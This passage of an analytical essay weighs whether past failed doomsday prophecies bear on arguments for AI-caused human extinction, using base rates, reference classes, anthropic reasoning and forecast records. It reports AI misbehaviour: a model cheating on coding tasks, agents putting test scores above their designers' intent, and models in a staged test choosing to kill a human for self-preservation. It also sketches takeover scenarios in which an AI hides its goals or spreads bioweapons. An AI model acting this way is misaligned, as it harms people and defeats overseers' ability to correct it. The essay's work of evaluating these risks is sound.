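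The figure is rough. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2, and nobody thinks the first prophet of doom had an even chance of being right. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which gives about 0.25%. The count may also exaggerate how much evidence there is. The American radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the world would end in September 1994, then in May 2011, then in October 2011. His three failures are mostly evidence about one man's method. If the 200 prophecies came from only 40 independent sources, and we counted each source once, the rule would give 1/42, or about 2.4%.

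The 0.5% depends on the conditions in which past prophecies were made as well as on the prophets' skill. A man who predicts rain every morning in the Sahara might be wrong 200 days in a row. If he moves to Bergen, on the rainy coast of Norway, and keeps making the same prediction, he will be right most of the time without having become a better forecaster. Similarly, the failure of 200 prophecies shows that the prophets had no special knowledge and that the world rarely ends in the sort of period they lived in, but it can't show whether a new technology has changed the conditions.

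The last step, adjustment, is therefore important, and a critic who stops at 0.5% has left it out. To illustrate his rule, Laplace calculated that someone who knew only that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years should bet 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise tomorrow. He immediately added that someone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. His rule is for people who know nothing except the count. For AI, we also have the five premises and the evidence about them. Suppose that evidence is 20 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds that the danger is real then rise from 1:201, or about 0.5%, to 20:201, or about 9%.

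### Warnings from experts

The count looks very different if the critic compares the AI warning with other expert warnings about technology, disease and resources. We can try this with five well-documented cases.

Ehrlich's prediction is the clearest failure. Harvests grew faster than the population, thanks partly to new varieties of wheat and rice. He can't claim that his warning averted disaster, because he had written in 1968 that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the death rate.

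Another doomsday prediction failed in 1976. An influenza virus killed a soldier at an American army base, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the virus hardly spread beyond the base and the vaccinations proved unnecessary.

Ozone depletion is the best example in defense of people who give warnings. Governments phased out CFCs, and the worst did not happen. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFCs had not been phased out, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

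The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that these machines would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and very little went wrong, possibly because the repairs worked. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy did much less and also had few failures, although those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

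In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of health experts and officials, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. The World Health Organization estimates that it led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years, so the warning partly came true.

| Warning | Did the disaster happen? | Was the danger real? |
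|---|---|---|
| Mass starvation in the 1970s | No | No |
| Swine flu in 1976 | No | No |
| Loss of the ozone layer | No, after prevention | Yes |
| Y2K | No, after prevention | Probably |
| A respiratory pandemic | In part | Yes |

If a warning counts as a success only when the whole disaster happens, none of the five succeeded, and Laplace's rule gives the next warning a 1/7 (14%) chance of success. Counting the pandemic as a success raises this to 2/7 (29%). If a warning counts as a success when the danger was real, even if people then prevented the disaster, three succeeded and the chance is 4/7 (57%). The extinction argument's conclusion is that AI could kill everyone, so the last definition fits it best. The first two are more relevant to whether a person will be alive in 2040.

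These percentages are not very reliable, since one more case would change them noticeably. Fame also affects which cases people count. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread so widely when so many others did not. A future list of warnings about AI will probably include Coxon's and leave out most of the others. People also remember spectacular mistakes more easily than problems that someone quietly fixed before they caused a disaster.

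Defenders also need independent evidence that a disaster would otherwise have happened before they count it as prevented. European villagers once rang church bells to drive away hail, and a bell-ringer could claim credit for every storm that missed the fields. NASA's simulation provides some independent evidence for ozone depletion, but the evidence for Y2K is less clear.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who call AI pessimists doomsday prophets, draws too strong a conclusion from a similar count. Its contributor Will Petillo considers four warnings that had wide expert support: overpopulation, ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear war. He judges the first false and the others true or probably true, but averted or mostly averted. He concludes that we should assume by default that the threat from AI is real. Petillo admits that he worked from memory and that his judgments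 are partly subjective. More importantly, most of these warnings were about disasters that many people would have survived. They support taking experts seriously when they warn of great harm, but are much weaker evidence for a warning of human extinction.

### The reference class problem

The critic can get 0.5% or 57% from the same rule, depending on which past cases she chooses and what she counts as success. Part of this difference comes from the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability can depend on which class is used. An insurer who wants to know whether a 60-year-old customer who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80 gets one answer from the figures for smokers and another from the figures for marathon runners, and neither is simply his chance of survival.

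In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects not just theories that define probability as frequency, as people often assume, but also other theories, at least those that tell us enough to guide our decisions. He separates the question of what probabilities are from the question of which one to use. He answers the first by arguing that a probability is always relative to some condition. A person has one chance of living to 80 given that they smoke and another given that they run marathons, and there need not be a single chance that is independent of any condition. He concedes that this does not tell the insurer which condition to use.

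If all we know about a warning is that it is a dated prophecy of the end, 0.5% may be a fair estimate of the chance that it is right. It does not follow that the chance is still 0.5% given everything else we know about AI. A defender of the extinction argument who relies only on the class of expert warnings makes the same mistake of ignoring the other evidence.

Hans Reichenbach advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics, so the insurer should look for figures on marathon runners who smoke. For AI, the corresponding class would be predictions of human extinction that many relevant experts take seriously and that describe how it would happen. Nuclear war may belong there, though most experts on it expect some people to survive. Few others come to mind, and a class with one or two members has no useful base rate. When there are too few statistics, Reichenbach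 advised gathering more information.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual prediction. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its estimates are accurate for smokers, for runners and for people who are both. Estimates of the risk from superintelligent machines can't be checked this way, because there is no large set of cases in which people built them.

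The problem also arises if the critic counts years instead of warnings. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses the view that it would be a strange coincidence to live in the century of something as momentous as an apocalypse. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so a person who lives for 100 years has about a 0.03% chance of being alive for the largest asteroid strike in human history. That calculation works because the timing of asteroid strikes doesn't depend on what people are doing. The timing of new weapons does, so they were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in any given century of the Stone Age. *Memetic Judo #1* makes a related point with an image it credits to the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. The "blast radius" of the most dangerous technology has grown from the reach of a club to the cities that a nuclear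 arsenal could destroy, and it may one day include the whole earth.

That is also an extrapolation from the past, and critics can point out that people have become much better at preventing famine and deadly disease over the same period. Deciding which trend matters requires examining how AI would cause harm and what could stop it, which brings the dispute back to the five premises.

### If nobody could record a success

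Defenders sometimes reply that the track record could not have looked any different. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to add it to the list, so we would see only failed predictions whether extinction was very unlikely or we had been very lucky. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because nobody could have observed some of the outcomes. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post that first appeared on the blog Cold Button Issues, uses it to argue that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be good at predicting doom.

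The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is about asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars. Scientists use traces of past events to estimate how often these occur. Ćirković and colleagues argue that such estimates are systematically too low, because observers cannot find traces of an event that would have prevented their own existence.

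*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that they are not. Thomas imagines a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption may end all life. Jack, who lives there many generations later, knows how deadly the eruptions are and wants to work out how often they happen.

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a planet has a 50% chance of an eruption and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, and life survives on five of the 50 that do. Of the 55 planets that still have life, five have had an eruption, which is one in eleven. The true chance was one in two, so the survivors' records make eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are.

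Thomas argues that Jack should not multiply the rate he finds by 5.5, as the selection effect seems to require, because that correction ignores how long life on Jack's planet has lasted. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations, and wonders whether the true chance per generation is one in eleven or one in two. Life would have had about a 39% chance of lasting eleven generations at the lower rate, but only about a 0.14% chance at the higher one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. The selection effect favours the higher rate, but only by about four to one, since that is how much more probable a record with exactly one eruption is at that rate, given that life survived. Together, the evidence still favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1, so Jack should believe his records.

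Thomas adds a second character, Jill, who studies Jack's planet from Mars. She would exist even if everyone on Jack's planet had died, so no selection effect applies to her. Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption, but he and Jill have the same evidence about the planet's history, so Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions.

Thomas acknowledges that one of his assumptions is controversial, namely that people can reason from known chances without first settling how likely they were to exist at all. Some philosophers would start from that question. But others have reached his conclusion more simply. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* pointed out that the rate of a disaster affects our survival only through the disasters that actually happen. Once we know which ones happened, we learn nothing more about the rate from our survival. *Against Anthropic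 Shadow*, an earlier post, also defends the ordinary estimate, although its author worries about missing something that many clever people can see.

If Thomas is right, our long survival is evidence that natural extinction is rare. But it provides little evidence about the risk from AI, because for nearly all of that time there was no advanced AI to survive. A man who has never been in a car can't cite forty years without a crash as evidence that he would drive safely. Defenders can make this point without any theory of selection effects.

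Selection also matters less to the list of failures than it first appears, because many of the prophecies on it were not about extinction. The followers of the American preacher William Miller, who gathered to meet Christ in October 1844, expected to exist afterwards and would have known if he had come. The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive to record it, and so would the oil shortage Carter predicted. A critic who counts only predictions of this kind avoids the survivor objection.

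Smaller disasters are also evidence about larger ones. If a hazard often came close to killing everyone, we would expect to find many occasions on which it killed a tenth or half of humanity. Another commenter on the same post observes that scientists know of few near misses, if any, from asteroids or supervolcanoes. For AI, the equivalent would be a record of increasingly large accidents, which survivors could study.

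### What a 10% forecast predicts

Many people who worry about AI give extinction a probability, such as 10%, rather than predicting that it will happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and the day stays dry, nobody should call her wrong, because she expected a dry day. Similarly, if someone gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone by some date, the date will usually pass safely even if the estimate is correct.

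A run of failed predictions is more informative than a single one. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to each of twenty independent disasters, and none of them happens. If the forecasts are right, each disaster has a 90% chance of not happening, so the chance that none happens is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%, which is unusual but not remarkable. It would take 44 such disasters not happening to bring the chance below 1%.

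Still, twenty forecasts that pass without disaster should make a listener more sceptical. The probability of twenty such outcomes is about 12% if the chance of disaster each time is 10%, as the forecasters say, and about 98% if it is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one to eight. If she began by thinking the two views equally likely, she should now give the forecasters' view a probability of about 11%. So the critic can say that a record of false alarms is some evidence against the forecasters, even when each alarm came with a modest probability.

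Failed predictions count separately only if they are about independent events. If twenty researchers each give the same disaster a 10% chance, there is only one event, with a 90% chance of not happening by their estimates, so a critic cannot count its absence as twenty failures.

Human Progress, a website about long-term improvements in human life, compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with Ehrlich and repeats a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich. Brand asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before people admit that their reason for expecting the end may have been wrong. The answer depends on how much risk they predicted. Someone who claims a 10% risk every year should doubt that figure somewhat after twenty years without a disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% a year would expect to get through twenty years safely about nine times in ten, so doing so should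 barely change their mind.

Brand's question is fair to ask of people who give no probability, since no number of years without a catastrophe could count against them. It is even fairer to ask of people who were certain. Ehrlich said that the famine would happen, so he could not defend himself by saying that he had given it only a 10% chance. If a pessimist about AI says that everyone will certainly be dead by 2030, anyone alive in 2031 will disprove it.

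### Coffee, halibut and shared causes

Ehrlich was wrong about food, but it is not obvious why that should affect our view of AI. Alexander made this objection in a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, after reading an online thread about how people had once feared coffee. The thread's lesson was that AI would turn out to be safe, as coffee had. He called this the coffeepocalypse argument, and compared it to arguing that somebody once wrongly thought halibut were not a kind of fish, so AI is also a kind of fish.

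Alexander then looks for a better argument that people might have in mind. Those who mention coffee may mean that new technologies usually turn out fine, but they also mention overpopulation, which is not a technology. They may instead mean that the world never ends, but Ehrlich did not predict that it would, and mass deaths have happened, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

Alexander takes more seriously the idea that one example is meant to remind listeners of many. Someone who hears about the panic over coffee may also remember those over marijuana and violent video games, and conclude that people often worry about nothing. Alexander answers with cases where people worried too little. Tobacco killed huge numbers of people, and lead in petrol poisoned children. To argue from past false alarms, a critic would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and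 Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

An example's value as evidence also depends on how someone found it. If a critic picked one past fear at random from a complete list and it proved groundless, that would be slight evidence that most fears are groundless. If she went looking for a groundless fear, finding one shows only that at least one existed, which everybody knew. Alexander accepts that this problem applies to his own side's examples too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By itself, this example shows only that one confident denial was wrong.

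Coffee is a poor example of a failed prediction. Rulers feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and Alexander notes that people did organise there before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

To answer Alexander, a critic has to identify a cause that the past errors share with the present fear. Halibut have nothing to do with AI, but if the mechanic who served the forty customers has a faulty gauge and uses it on the forty-first car, his earlier mistakes bear on that car, even if it is a different make.

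General explanations of doomsday predictions are not very convincing. A critic may attribute the predictions to a bias towards fear, but people also have a bias towards ignoring unpleasant possibilities, and someone would have to show which is stronger. The Palladium essay on fears of technological doom suggests that many of these fears share a pattern, but they could recur because weapons keep getting more powerful.

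A better explanation is that doomsayers underestimate how people will respond. Ehrlich projected population growth but paid too little attention to how plant breeders and farmers would respond to it. Forecasts that oil will run out tend to treat proven reserves as a fixed stock, although when the price rises, companies look for more oil and drivers buy smaller cars. If the extinction argument rests on the same mistake, Ehrlich's failure is relevant to it after all. Developers may learn to set the goals of advanced systems reliably, which would make premise 2 false, and people may resist a takeover better than premise 4 assumes. This explanation applies to particular premises, and a critic can support it with evidence about how developers respond when systems misbehave.

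A defender can reply that people adapt to famine and scarcity because these get worse by stages. People notice a bad harvest or a higher price at the pump, and they have time to try a second remedy if the first one fails. An AI system that hid its goals until it was strong enough to win might give no such warning. So the comparison with Ehrlich is good if AI becomes dangerous gradually and visibly, but poor if people can't recover from the first serious failure. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for gradual and visible danger, because it did real harm and people found out about it. It doesn't show that a more capable system would be as easy to catch.

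The critic also has to consider that people adapted partly because they were warned. Governments banned CFCs because chemists had alarmed them, and companies fixed the Y2K bug because engineers had warned them what would happen otherwise. Someone who expects humanity to deal with AI in the same way is partly relying on other people to take the warnings seriously.

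## Separating criticism of origin from criticism of method

People who call the fear of AI extinction a religion are often criticizing how the belief is held rather than where it came from. They may mean that nothing could prove it wrong, that its predicted dates keep changing, that its followers believe whatever a few leaders tell them, or that they shun anyone who doubts. Each of these would be a fault in any belief, including one about house prices. Replying "genetic fallacy" doesn't answer these criticisms, because that fallacy concerns a belief's origin.

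Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, give the clearest example of criticism of method. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that the best-known case for extinction is closer to theology than to science. By theology they mean elaborate theories about ultra-powerful beings that do not exist, defended with long chains of abstract reasoning and explained through parables. Sounding religious or being wrong isn't enough to make a belief theological in this sense. They wouldn't apply the term to belief in a flat earth, because it starts from observations, however badly people interpret them. Whether their description of the extinction case is fair depends on how people argue for the danger, not on where they got the idea.

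### Whether anything could prove it wrong

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. A horoscope's prediction of "changes" this month comes close, since some change always happens.

Barnett and colleagues make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that today's training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues found that the chapter defending this argument contains almost no experimental evidence but includes an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list some real cases that they think fit a theory of alien drives, including a model that regularly cheated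 on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and antisemitism are familiar human failings.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence because developers trained the systems to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that one could dismiss anybody's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

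The comparison leaves out our long experience with colleagues, who almost never poison each other. Nobody has such experience with machines more capable than all humans. If a safe system and a dangerous one would behave equally well today, the likelihood ratio is 1, and good behaviour is not evidence of either safety or danger. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need other evidence for premise 2, that developers cannot reliably set a system's goals.

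Barnett and colleagues also seem to contradict themselves when they call the theory untestable. If it predicts that today's chatbots will plot murder, it has failed a test, so it was testable. They are more consistent when they criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's conduct. They say the two men did not foresee language models that would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards claimed that their theory had always allowed for them. A historian could check this against what the two men wrote at the time. If the charge is right, it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's reliability as forecasters, but somebody else might still defend premise 2 in a testable form.

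Several people objected to the essay when a reader reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter argued that many dangers are matters of logic and may not appear until systems are very capable. On this argument, if a person can already work out how a system might deceive its trainers, a future system could too, even if current models can't. Engineers reason like this when they calculate that a bridge will collapse under a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it, but they rely on a theory of steel that others have tested on thousands of beams. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They ask only for a similar kind of theory, one that makes testable predictions about earlier systems.

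The same commenter complained that when researchers demonstrate bad behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The complaint is fair, because a critic who rejects the theory for lack of experiments, and then rejects every experiment, makes his own view hard to falsify. Another reader called the alien preferences a distraction, since a human who became superintelligent could be dangerous out of ordinary selfishness. This helps the five-premise argument, because premise 2 requires only that a system's goals conflict with ours.

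### What one could observe for each premise

Premise 1, that developers will build systems far more capable than humans, is the easiest to test. If progress stopped for a decade while companies kept spending, everyone should doubt it. So far the evidence mostly supports it. By November 2026 the leading models were superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. On 5 November it reported that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the finding. OpenAI then released richer data about its own work and found, on a similar measure,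 only a small increase in pace.

Public test scores do not settle the matter either, because people disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away. It describes this as a crucial difference between people at Mechanize and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who expects such AI sooner.

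If Premise 2 is true, developers will keep finding behaviour they did not intend, even after they have tried to remove it. Mother Jones describes the Hugging Face attack as an example, because the agents put scoring well on a test above what their designers wanted. But Barnett and colleagues note that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Both observations can be correct, since a system may follow nearly all its instructions and still break rules when a high score is at stake.

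Barnett and colleagues also criticize the theory behind the book's version of this premise, and their argument here is about how machines learn, not about religion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to evolution, which gave humans a love of ice cream that nobody could have predicted. But evolution can change only an animal's genes, which don't record what the animal learns during its life. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which directly adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like bringing up a child. Someone who grows up where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree.

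If premise 3 is right and control helps with almost any goal, systems should sometimes resist being switched off or gather resources they weren't told to gather. The book's appendix cites a scenario Anthropic constructed in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. This shows that models can act on such a reason, but not how often they would outside a staged test. If capable agents had many real opportunities to gain control over several years and almost never took them, the argument would be much weaker, because it depends on systems acting on their reasons for seeking control.

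Premise 4 is that a system could take control against human resistance. People can observe only the early stages of this, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, when it would be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot conquer the world. They expect people to find and correct faults during these stages. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to win, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Researchers can test part of this dispute now by checking whether a safety method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next, more capable one.

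Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to scenarios in which people gradually lose control. In two of these, he finds plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He thinks people would notice, argue and organise, as they have with earlier technologies. Anyone who predicts a gradual loss of control should therefore explain why such resistance would fail.

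Nobody would be left to confirm premise 5, that everyone would die, but experts can examine the proposed mechanisms. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, an AI system secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Biologists can judge whether such a weapon could infect almost everyone unnoticed, and engineers whether drones could reach a submarine. If every proposed mechanism failed this scrutiny, we should doubt the premise. An advocate may reply that a superintelligence would think of something better. The charge of unfalsifiability is correct about that reply, because no number of failed mechanisms could count against it.

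### Updating and rescuing

The radio preacher Harold Camping named a day in May 2011 for God's judgment of the world. When nothing happened, he said that God had judged the world spiritually, which nobody could see, and that its physical destruction would follow in October. He rescued his prediction by changing what it meant. By contrast, a builder who says that a kitchen will probably take six weeks, then says nine after finding rotten floorboards, is revising an uncertain estimate because she has learned something.

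Critics who say that predicted dates for AI keep moving usually have *AI 2027* in mind. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland lists the dates by which he and Kokotajlo have, at various times, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving. The group currently defines AGI as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

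| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The 2070 figure is Lifland's guess from an older forecast with a different format. Still, a prophet trying to save a failing prediction moves the date later, and for years both men mostly moved their dates earlier.

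Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. Lifland objected that the group had never been confident about 2027. It was their most likely single year, which can come well before the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a train is most likely to arrive at 6:05 but is often very late. The chance that it has arrived may not reach 50% until 6:20. Lifland is right about the statistics, but the group should have expected readers of a scenario called *AI 2027* to remember the year.

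The group has also graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. A different way of averaging would have produced 75% or 84%, but the group thought it gave too much weight to computing power and chose the lower figure. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a test of programming skill by the middle of the year, and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters who grade themselves deserve some suspicion, and one reader thought the group had been kind to a vague prediction that models would update "frequently". But Camping never published a comparable assessment. Nearly all of these grades concern premise 1, so even a perfect score would not have shown that AI could kill people.

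The forecasts moved again on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong, listed possible reasons and said they could not yet choose between them.

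This is updating, but a critic can still say it was done badly, because the largest single reason for the change was a report with its key evidence blacked out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also worries about extinction, makes almost the opposite complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks the forecasters should have shortened their estimates months earlier, and that some of them are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

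In TheZvi's *AI #194*, Mowshowitz argues that if 2027 passes quietly, the AI Futures Project should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave her about a 71% chance when others gave her 99%. After a Clinton win, a voter who had trusted both forecasts equally would have lowered their confidence in Silver's from 50% to about 42%. The AI Futures Project stands to lose more. If "probably" means 60%, its forecast gives a quiet year a 40% chance, while a sceptic might give it 95%. After a quiet year, someone who had trusted both equally should lower their confidence in the project's forecast to about 30%. That would be a serious loss of credibility, and the group should not avoid it by calling a minor delay at one company a slowdown.

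Forecasters can prevent such escapes by saying beforehand what would prove them wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would change each verdict. Clear terms matter too, because nobody can grade a forecast until its author says what it means. When Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee remarked that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

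### What happened when prophecy failed

Critics who expect AI pessimists to keep believing whatever happens can cite a famous study. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, an American who said she received messages from beings in space, predicted a catastrophic flood and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter secretly joined her group to see what its members would do when the flood didn't come. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the believers held on to their faith more firmly and began to look for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they know or have done, and thought that winning converts would ease it.

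In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) says that nearly the opposite happened. In his account, Martin took back her claims, and the group stopped trying to convert people and broke up. He worked from archives only recently opened to researchers, and he accuses the psychologists of serious misconduct. The allegations in the abstract include fake psychic messages and interference in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the study's climactic events.

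According to Skeptophilia, Kelly became suspicious because later studies of other groups had generally failed to find the same pattern. The journalist Ryan Whalen, quoted in SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), says some people do not think Kelly's evidence completely overturns the older work. Cognitive dissonance also has support from laboratory experiments unrelated to flying saucers.

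If Kelly is right, critics lose their best-known example of believers who became more fervent after a prediction failed. Even if Festinger was right, that only suggests AI pessimists may behave the same way after a missed date, and someone would have to observe whether they do. Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their estimates during 2025, when progress looked slow, which isn't how Festinger's believers behaved. But the date of their central prediction hasn't passed, so they haven't yet faced the hardest test.

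### Deference and dissent

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky the central figure of the AI safety community, but say that no single text unites it. The evidence that its members know each other well is stronger. Mother Jones describes the nonprofits most concerned with extinction as a small world. Two of the people who gave the most alarming warnings in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra and OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, are married to each other. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. One co-author of its report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and turned it down.

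Friends can agree and be right, but their friendship affects how much independent evidence their agreement provides. After METR's report, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano all issued more urgent warnings in the same week. Those warnings were mostly based on that one report, so Dennis, who believes in the danger because experts do, should not count them as three separate discoveries.

The public may defer too much as well. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is dismayed that journalists barely asked where the claim made by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, came from. Ball thinks they assumed that people who build a technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% risk of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's essay is an opinion piece with a few examples,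 so it can't show how common such deference is. If he is right, widespread public alarm adds little evidence beyond the testimony of the people who caused it.

The public record on dissent looks better than the word "cult" suggests. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety organization put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%. He thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expected it sooner than most, for their help. The AI Futures Project promised $500 to a critic who found mistakes in its forecasting model, although it rejected his main conclusions. One reader commenting on the essay by Barnett and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against believers in short timelines.

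These critics are a biased sample because all of them were heard. A junior researcher who kept quiet, or who left because colleagues didn't welcome her doubts, would not appear among them. An anonymous survey of current and former members would be much better evidence than a handful of friendly exchanges.

Some people judge the community by its manner instead. Shyam Sankar sees its members as fanatics, while Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, finds safety researchers strangely calm. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, wrote a long, careful post giving perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg says he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed that. He also says he is not judging whether the researchers' predictions are true.

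A community with all these faults could still be right. Seventh-day Adventists emerged from the movement that expected Christ to return in 1844. Their prophet, Ellen White, told them that tobacco was a poison, and many gave it up on her authority about a century before medical researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer. An outsider in 1860 had little reason to believe her, but her followers' obedience was no evidence that tobacco was safe.

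### The secular-history test

A criticism is about origin if it would not count against the same idea with a wholly secular history. In such a history, engineers might have first worked out the five premises while studying the safety of factory machinery, in a country with no stories about the end of the world.

The remark that the fear is the Book of Revelation with computers would not apply if the extinction arguments had a different cultural origin. Marc Andreessen's complaint that there is no testable hypothesis would still apply, and so would Sankar's claim that the prophecies have no technical basis. His phrase "doomsday cult" would still apply only if he meant that members obey leaders and punish doubt, which he would have to show.

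A criticism can pass this test and still have no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today, partly by attracting hype and investment. They doubt this causal claim, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Even if the objection is correct, it is only a reason to talk about something else, because a risk can get too much attention and still be real.

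Other criticisms need rewording before anyone can apply the test. Barnett and colleagues call the book's conclusion "eschatological" because it allows only two outcomes, either we succeed in giving AI the right goals or everyone dies. An engineer with no interest in religion could make the same complaint by asking why AI could not cause a disaster that most people would survive and learn from. A defender of the book would then have to explain why the first serious failure would kill everyone.

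## Deciding how far to change one's confidence

Someone may accept that a religious origin does not refute an argument and still wonder whether to worry a little less. They can work this out using the likelihood ratio from the parcel example. The answer depends on whether their confidence rests on a vague impression, the word of experts, or an examination of the five premises. Nobody has measured the probabilities needed for the calculations here, so all the inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

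### Resemblance alone

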